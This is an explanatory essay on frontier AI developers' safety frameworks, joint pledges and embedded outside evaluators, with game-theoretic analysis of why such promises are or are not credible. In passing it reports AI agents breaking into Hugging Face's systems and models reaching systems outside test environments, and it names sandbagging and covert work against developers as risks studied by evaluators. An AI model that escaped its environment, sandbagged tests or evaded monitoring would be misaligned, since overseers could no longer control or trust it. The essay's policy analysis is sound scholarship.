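# Public safety commitments by frontier AI developers and their effects on incentives

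## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what does it bind them to?

A public safety commitment is a published promise by an AI developer about how it will build, test or release its AI systems. The commitments that draw the most attention come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have signed joint pledges at the request of governments, and most have also written a safety framework, a policy for how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve such frameworks, from companies as different as Anthropic, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet firm Naver.

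No law required developers to publish the early documents. California and the European Union now require some disclosures of this sort, but most of the promises remain voluntary, and a company can usually rewrite its own framework. People therefore disagree about what the documents are worth. A sceptic can question the value of a promise that its maker may withdraw at any time, while a defender can answer that employees, customers and rivals act on published promises even when no court will enforce them. Assessing either argument requires knowing what the companies have promised, which is often less than the word "commitment" suggests.

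### Four kinds of statement

Developers mix descriptions of current practice, plans, goals and commitments, often within one document. These kinds of statement differ in what would count as going back on them.

Some safety publications describe what a company is doing now. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) were beginning independent evaluations of the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend). It also described the working rules, which cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If such a description is false, the company has misled people, but the description alone does not oblige OpenAI to keep the assessors next year.

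A plan states what a company intends to do. For example, OpenAI wrote in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the highest danger level. A company that drops a plan has not broken its word, though dropping it may be unwise and may disappoint people who relied on it.

A goal is a result that a company says it will try to achieve. In December 2026, the White House announced dates for a set of industry pledges and wrote that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). A company whose committee first meets in February has missed the goal, but it has still kept its pledge if it made an honest attempt to meet the date.

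A commitment is a promise to do something or achieve a result, and a company that fails to deliver has broken it. Some commitments are unilateral, meaning the developer promises to act regardless of what other developers do. For example, OpenAI promises to release information about its safety tests with every major deployment. Other commitments are conditional and take effect only if something happens. The condition can be a model's capability, as in OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest danger level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It can also be the conduct of rivals, as when a company offers to slow down if its competitors do.

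Readers tend to treat weak statements as stronger than they are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the December dates as "binding" deadlines, although the White House had written "will aim to" about the board committee and reserved "committed" for another item. Developers sometimes state only a goal where readers would most want a commitment. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind writes that it will "aim to" share relevant information with the authorities if a model has reached a critical danger level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

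### The parts of a safety framework

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks have much the same parts, partly because developers borrow from one another. OpenAI notes that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. Google DeepMind's current text is version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, which the company still listed as the latest on its page *Frontier Safety* in late July. OpenAI's version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still using the framework's danger levels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'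 cybersecurity rating*, but other parts of the wording may have changed.

A framework begins with the threats it covers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI systems that accelerate AI research. An area qualifies only if

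- there is a plausible path from AI to the harm,
- OpenAI can measure the relevant capability,
- the harm would be severe,
- people could not have brought it about with the tools of about 2021,
- and the damage would be immediate or beyond remedy.

Five further areas, including nuclear weapons and "sandbagging" (a model's underperformance on safety tests), are on a research list that carries lighter duties. Google DeepMind covers four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour; and automated AI research and misaligned models.

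The two lists differ on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. However, harmful manipulation is among the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, so readers need both documents for the full list of dangers.

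Developers also publish capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI uses two. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that a model delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

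Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical ones, in case a model reaches a critical level between rounds of testing. Developers' definitions vary widely in precision. An outsider with the right data could check OpenAI's one-fifth figure, but Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", and two honest experts could disagree about whether a model meets it.

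Developers then test how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and sets in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. It can also order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers. It tests versions of the model that almost never refuse a request, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. No score is decisive, and the people who read the results base their judgement on all the evidence. Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first general release and repeats the full assessment only when a later version seems meaningfully more capable. For automated AI research, it also looks at how far its models have accelerated its own work, because it thinks outsiders are unlikely to put more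 effort into this than Google does.

A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI sorts these into protection against malicious users (refusals, monitoring, identity checks), protection against a misaligned model, and security against theft. Google DeepMind separates safeguards on a model's use from the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It grades that security on a scale from the research institute RAND. At a critical level, Google DeepMind also requires a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Such measures cost money, and Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

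OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it calls its long tables of possible measures illustrative. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of developers' safety policies, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards sections generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He is right about the safeguards, but his verdict seems a little harsh for the whole document, because OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying a model, and anyone can see whether it has done so.

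The firmest-looking promise in OpenAI's framework is to halt development "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so the halt can end once it has settled on a standard. The company must then sufficiently minimise the risks during further development. Google DeepMind makes no comparable promise. When one of its models reaches a critical level for misuse, development may continue as long as the company judges the security of the weights to be adequate.

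So it matters who judges. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind discloses much less. The governance section of its framework is one paragraph long and names no body or official, and other sections assign approval to "the appropriate governance function". The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) welcomes the April update on balance but finds the governance section thin and the accountability to outsiders limited.

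OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also amend their frameworks without an outsider's consent. Both promise a review at least once a year. At OpenAI, a change goes from the advisory group to the chief executive, as does a decision to release a model. Google DeepMind sends changes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". It has published four versions in 23 months, the latest without a press release.

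A developer can also loosen its safeguards without amending its framework if the framework has a competitor clause, which lets it relax or change its duties because of what rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind has no such procedure. It may count rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk, and it may lower its security to match what others apply to similar models, without having to exceed their level or give public notice. The company argues that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole field adopts them. That may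 well be true, but it makes the clause easier to invoke when rivals are careless, which is also when the safeguards are most likely to matter.

### The joint pledges

If safeguards work best when everyone adopts them, the obvious remedy is for everyone to promise at once. Developers have tried this several times.

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises to the Biden administration (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, above all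 in cybersecurity and biology. They also promised to protect model weights, share safety findings with one another, tell the public more about what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, though apparently not text.

Ee and O'Brien also noted that the companies did not explain how they would decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, or how test results would affect a decision to deploy. A company could therefore find something alarming, release the model anyway and still keep its promise. The pledge also covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time.

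The next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, addressed that gap. Sixteen companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025, that stated the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Google DeepMind had become only the third frontier company with a framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and most of the twelve companies on METR's list published theirs later. Each company could set its own thresholds under the commitments, which is why the frameworks differ so much.

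The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported the same agreement under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is short, a page of text and a page of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four points:

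1. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
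4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

The Accord focuses more on the company and less on the model than the earlier pledges did. Outside testers in 2023 would check whether a model was dangerous, while auditors in 2026 are to check whether the developer's controls work. This is a real addition, but none of the Accord's four points sets a capability threshold or requires a company to hold back a model.

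The Accord has no legal force. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes the text at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps regardless. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the Accord as a step towards lighter oversight, since in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for government review of models before release.

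The commitments gained deadlines on 3 December, after officials met the companies (with SpaceX in place of xAI). CNA reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees to meet. LaCasse noted that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Even so, whether a company has hired an auditor is a yes-or-no question, and few earlier pledges were as easy for outsiders to check.

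The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III unveiled with technology leaders on 4 December 2026, are in substance goals, because it would be hard to name an act that plainly breaches them. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts discussions on international affairs, drafted the ten principles after a meeting at the king's Scottish house in September. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to LaCasse. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes the principles, under which AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always remain in control of it because the "stakes are ultimate". The foundation does not intend the principles to impose a system of regulation, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"*,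 and LaCasse called their binding force unclear.

| Document | Author | Can it change at will? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Yes; the chief executive decides and the board can overrule | Internal advisory group and board committee; outside testers when OpenAI sees a need | Internal corrective action; no outside penalty in the text |
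| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Yes, after internal review | Unnamed internal bodies; outsiders "where appropriate" | No penalty in the text |
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House with seven companies, later fifteen | No company can rewrite it alone, but any can walk away | No designated checker | No legal penalty in the pledge |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | British and South Korean governments with sixteen companies | The joint text is fixed, but each company writes and revises its own thresholds | Mainly the companies themselves | No legal penalty in the pledge |
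| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | White House with six companies | No company can rewrite it alone, but any can walk away | Internal team, an auditor whom the company hires, and a board committee | No enforcement mechanism; consequences of a missed deadline unknown |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Ditchley Foundation with the companies | Unclear | No known checker | No known penalty; binding force unclear |

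## How can a public promise change what a developer and its rivals do?

Breaking most of these promises brings no legal penalty, so their effect depends on how the people who read them respond. A promise can bind a developer, by leaving it worse off if it later acts differently, or it can inform others about the developer's intentions. Martin observed in *International Institutions* (2010) that writers on international relations had often confused these two functions. A safety framework may serve one of them well and the other badly.

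### How readers give a promise force

The simplest way a public promise can change a developer's behavior is through embarrassment. A company that misses its own public target looks careless or dishonest, and its leaders may work to avoid that. This only works if outsiders can tell that the company fell short and the company cares what they think. Precise wording makes a failure easier to identify, since a developer can nearly always argue that it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk. Published reasoning also helps, because outsiders can check it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report (a recurring assessment of the risks its models pose) on AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample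 size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Anthropic could have avoided this correction by keeping its argument private, but it would have had less reason to improve the argument.

Promises can also help teams inside a company work towards the same goal. A frontier developer has researchers who want to train the next model, security engineers who want more time, and sales staff with customers waiting. If the company has said publicly that it will not release a model above a certain threshold without certain safeguards, all of them can see what has to be ready and when. Such a target is a forcing function, because it makes the organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Holden Karnofsky has described Anthropic's experience with this. The target must be specific enough for two teams to read it the same way, and someone must have the power to hold back a release if the work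 is unfinished. An internal target could achieve much of this, but outsiders may notice if leaders drop a public one.

Employees, customers and investors can use a published promise to put pressure on the company. An engineer who objects to a rushed release is in a stronger position if she can point to the company's own words. But these groups need to know what the company did, have some leverage over it, and care more about the promise than about what the company gains by breaking it. Skilled researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace, although those who own shares also profit from fast growth. Customers mostly feel the risks that affect their own business, and some investors may prefer the faster product. Former employees can speak more freely but have less influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)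 that former OpenAI safety researchers found the company's terms for outside evaluators unacceptable, but by then OpenAI had already signed the agreements.

Public statements can also create common knowledge of a risk. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without it, a developer may privately worry about its models and still race because it assumes its rivals are not worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to remove that assumption in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

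A warning works only if readers believe it, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture regulators. The warning must also make people more careful, which is not guaranteed. If a developer reveals that AI now does much of its research, governments may become alarmed, but rivals may try to do the same. Anthropic seems to share this concern. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

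Finally, a voluntary practice can become law. A company that already follows the practice has a reason to support the law, because its rivals would then have to bear a cost that it already bears. Anthropic has proposed a law that, according to The Decoder, would require covered developers to publish a safety framework, system cards for high-risk models and a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic already does most of these things.

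Turning a voluntary safety practice into law helps only if legislators choose a version worth having and companies don't argue that the voluntary version makes a law unnecessary. Critics of safety frameworks have worried about both points since 2023. A government that wants to be seen to act may adopt whatever the industry has already written, and a rule that companies find comfortable may then replace a stricter one. Supporters reply that governments were not about to pass the stricter rule, and that a tested procedure is easier to turn into law than an idea. Which side is right depends on how much political will there would have been without the frameworks, which nobody can observe directly.

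### Why some promises are more believable than others

A developer with no intention of being careful can publish the same words as a sincere one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies show good intentions, calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. The paper also notes that a signal's meaning can shift over time under perverse incentives. Having a safety framework may have shown unusual concern in 2023, when few companies had one, but it shows much less now that most large developers do.

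The usual solution to the problem of promises being easy to fake is a costly signal, a statement or act that is believable because an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating it. The idea has a long history in the study of war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can convince others that it means what it says, when a bluffing state would say the same. A leader can tie hands by making a public threat or promise, so that people at home will punish the leader for backing down, or sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops.

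Mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, while a leader who ties hands is penalised only for failing to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying hands. Tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who would be penalised for backing down may have to fight. Developers face a milder form of this problem, because a promise that is damaging to break remains so even if it turns out to be a mistake. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

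Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this work to AI. They described four mechanisms:

- **Tying hands** means making public commitments before an audience, such as a commitment to test and evaluate AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
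- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, such as the cost of letting others verify an AI system for as long as it is in use.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Research into models whose workings people can inspect is an example, because it may also lead to better products.

Imbrie and colleagues define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs rather badly, since the sender incurs those even if it keeps its word. Sunk costs are informative because an insincere company would rather have kept the money. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested the four mechanisms in experiments and found that each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, while reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

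A safety framework is mainly a developer's attempt to tie its own hands. Writing one costs very little, so the document itself is almost no evidence that the developer is sincere. The spending that follows is better evidence. A developer that builds secure data centres or lets outsiders examine its models year after year is paying sunk and instalment costs, although some of this spending would make commercial sense anyway, since a company also has selfish reasons to protect its models from theft. Money already spent does not by itself stop a company from breaking its promise later, but it makes the promise cheaper to keep, because a company that has already built its safeguards gains less by skipping them.

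A developer can usually take back its promise by publishing a new version of its framework, unlike the leaders Fearon describes, who tie their hands because they cannot take back a threat once a crisis has begun.

### What a right to amend does to a promise

In a hypothetical example, a developer that breaks a promise loses 50 through departing staff, lost customers and bad press. Occasionally it gets a chance to profit by breaking the promise. The profit, before subtracting that loss, is 20 with probability 0.7 and 100 with probability 0.3. The developer keeps its promise when the profit is 20, because breaking it would leave the company 30 worse off, and breaks it when the profit is 100, which leaves the company 50 better off. It therefore keeps its promise in 70% of these chances.

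Now suppose the developer can amend the promise first, which costs it 5 because of a few days of critical coverage. It keeps 15 when the profit is 20 and 95 when the profit is 100, so it amends in both cases, and the promise now holds 0% of the time. Breaking the promise would still cost 50, but the developer can always avoid that by amending.

This happens whenever amending costs less than 20. If it costs more, the promise again holds 70% of the time. A delay can have the same effect as a higher cost. Suppose that amending still costs 5, but the new text takes effect only after a notice period in which four-fifths of the profit disappears, perhaps because a rival has released a similar model. The profit of 20 shrinks to 4, which is less than the cost of amending. The profit of 100 shrinks to 20, so the developer would rather break its promise at once and keep 50. The promise therefore holds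 70% of the time, as it does when amending costs more than 20.

In the same example, outsiders learn more from a promise the developer cannot amend than from one it can amend at low cost. With no promise, the developer's average profit from these opportunities is 44 (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100). A promise it cannot amend reduces the average to 15, so a developer that cares only about profit would make it only if the goodwill it earned was worth more than 29. A promise it can amend for 5 reduces the average only to 39, so almost any developer would make it, and outsiders learn almost nothing from it.

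The 70% overstates how much the promise helps, for two reasons. The developer loses the 50 only if someone notices the breach, so if outsiders notice less than 40% of breaches, the expected loss falls below 20 and the promise fails against even the small temptation. The breaches may also be the most dangerous cases, because a release is likely to be most profitable when the model is far more capable than anything else on the market.

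In practice, amending a promise seems to have little consequence for a developer. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the safety level it called ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and the newsletter Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not met the original promise. According to the article, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had also promised. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website but did not flag it in its main list of revisions, and the consequence seems to have been a critical article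 seven months after the revision.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), accepts that companies must be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they could not risk writing strict ones. He objects to developers changing their thresholds when a model is about to cross them, which is when they are most likely to talk themselves into it. He wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and he thinks companies should sometimes keep to a rule and accept what they lose by it, even when they have come to think it is silly. In the example above, this would mean a large penalty for amending once the developer knows that it stands to gain 100, and a smaller one before that.

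### What happens when a rival is watching

Many of the developer's temptations come from competitors. Suppose two developers each choose between being careful, which means testing thoroughly and holding back a model until its safeguards are ready, and being fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 8. If both are fast, each gets 4. If only one is careful, it gets 0. The table shows one developer's payoff, and the result depends on what that developer gets for being fast alone.

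| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 6 in the easy case, 10 in the hard case | 4 |

In the easy case, a developer whose rival is careful gets 8 by being careful too and 6 by cheating, so neither wants to cheat. But a developer that is careful alone gets 0, while two that race get 4 each. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if a developer thinks the chance p that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds (the point at which 8p exceeds 6p + 4(1 − p)). Two well-meaning companies can end up racing because each doubts the other. Credible conditional commitments solve this problem. If each developer promises to be careful as long as the other is, and each believes the other, both will be careful and neither has a reason to change its mind. A unilateral commitment would also work if the rival believed it, but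 the developer that made it would get 0 if the rival did not believe it and raced.

In the hard case, a developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 10 rather than 8 if the rival is careful, and 4 rather than 0 if the rival is fast. Both developers therefore go fast and get 4, although each would get 8 if both were careful. If one developer unilaterally promises to be careful and keeps its promise, the rival can go fast and get 10. A conditional promise does not help by itself, because each developer has a reason to break it once the other is being careful.

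Penalties can fix this if someone detects the breach. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty is F, being fast alone is worth 10 − qF, which is less than 8 once qF exceeds 2. A penalty of 4 is enough if outsiders catch more than half of all breaches. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, but it doesn't help if there is no penalty.

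When the race has many rounds, the rival's response can serve as a penalty for cheating. A developer that cheats gains 2 in the current round but loses 4 in every later round if its rival responds by going fast permanently. Cheating therefore leaves a developer worse off if it expects to compete for years and expects its rival to notice. A developer that thinks the next breakthrough will decide the race expects no later rounds, so this penalty does not deter it.

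It is hard to know which case the industry is in, and it may differ between companies. A developer very worried about a catastrophe may value being fast alone at 6, while a less worried rival values it at 10. The worried developer's conditional promise would then not restrain the rival. That developer might do more good by publishing evidence of the danger, because a rival convinced by it would value the lead less.

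### Competitor clauses

In the example with two developers, a competitor clause is a promise to be careful unless the rival is fast. A good argument for such clauses is that a developer that can loosen its safeguards when a rival does will end up with something near 4 instead of 0, so it can promise care without being certain what everyone else will do. The rival also knows from the clause that it will not be alone in front for long.

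This argument assumes that developers can see what their rivals are doing. Suppose two careful developers each have a 10% chance, in every round of releases, of wrongly concluding that the other has reduced its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% in a single round and 88% over ten rounds. The mistaken developer may then invoke its competitor clause and reduce its own safeguards. If the other developer has a similar clause, it may respond to this real reduction by doing the same.

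The effect of the clause therefore depends on its details. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 guards against such mistakes because the company must first confirm what its rival has done and then stay more protective than that rival. If two rivals both had this clause, neither could use it to become less protective than the other, so the decline would stop. But Google DeepMind may lower its security all the way to its rivals' level. If every developer had that rule, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Because Google DeepMind does not have to announce the change, its rivals might learn of it late or misjudge how far it went.

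OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has released something. But developers also use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months before release, so a company could race ahead this way without giving its rivals the evidence the clause requires.

### Did one company's framework lead others to write theirs?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete says it was the first policy of its kind and that other leading companies then adopted similar ones. This looks like good evidence that one developer's promise can change what its rivals do, especially since the later documents borrow from the earlier ones.

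However, most of the frameworks appeared only after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies had promised governments they would write one. Anthropic's example probably explains the form of the later frameworks better than the decision to write them. It may still have contributed to that decision indirectly, because the governments in Seoul could ask for something that already existed.

Even if Anthropic caused the whole spread, that would not show that rivals will copy a burdensome restraint, because the document requires little of them and they can amend it. A promise that gives outsiders access to what happens inside the company is a better test, and there has been one since September 2026.

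### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He set out three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

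Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting the evaluators but left limits on progress to be agreed with others. This makes sense given the two-developer example, in which a company that slows down alone risks getting 0. A company that admits evaluators alone gives up much less. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and their training. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In the example, admitting evaluators raises q.

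Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day. The theory of conditional commitments would predict something close to this, with one rival making a promise in response to another's. But Altman gave up almost nothing by pledging that day, and the two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent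 chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers of access, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage, and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

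Three weeks later, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was a first example of this in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post. That sounds broader than the narrow categories of October, though the assessment may have had separate terms. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR described which important evidence it could not discuss, so they know roughly how much. Redactions had mattered little to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Research acceleration is more commercially sensitive, and verification may be hardest on the subjects that rivals care about most.

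OpenAI's scheme with four outside assessors followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. OpenAI lets assessors see some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

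Most outside commentators thought that this fell short of the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, in a passage that Head Topics reproduced. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation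 has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's right to publish is also stronger than some of the criticism suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

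The limits on staff contact seem to be the most serious weakness. A worried engineer can tell an evaluator where to look, whereas documents and test results show only what the company chose to record. An evaluator who can talk only to approved staff is likely to miss more breaches, and in the example with two rivals, the necessary penalty grew quickly as detection fell.

Mowshowitz was glad the scheme existed and thought the evaluators were well chosen, but noticed that OpenAI presented it as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is easier to meet because it requires an independent assessment of the company's controls but not employee-like access. If OpenAI keeps describing the scheme this way, it will have replaced a strong promise with a weaker one without formally amending anything.

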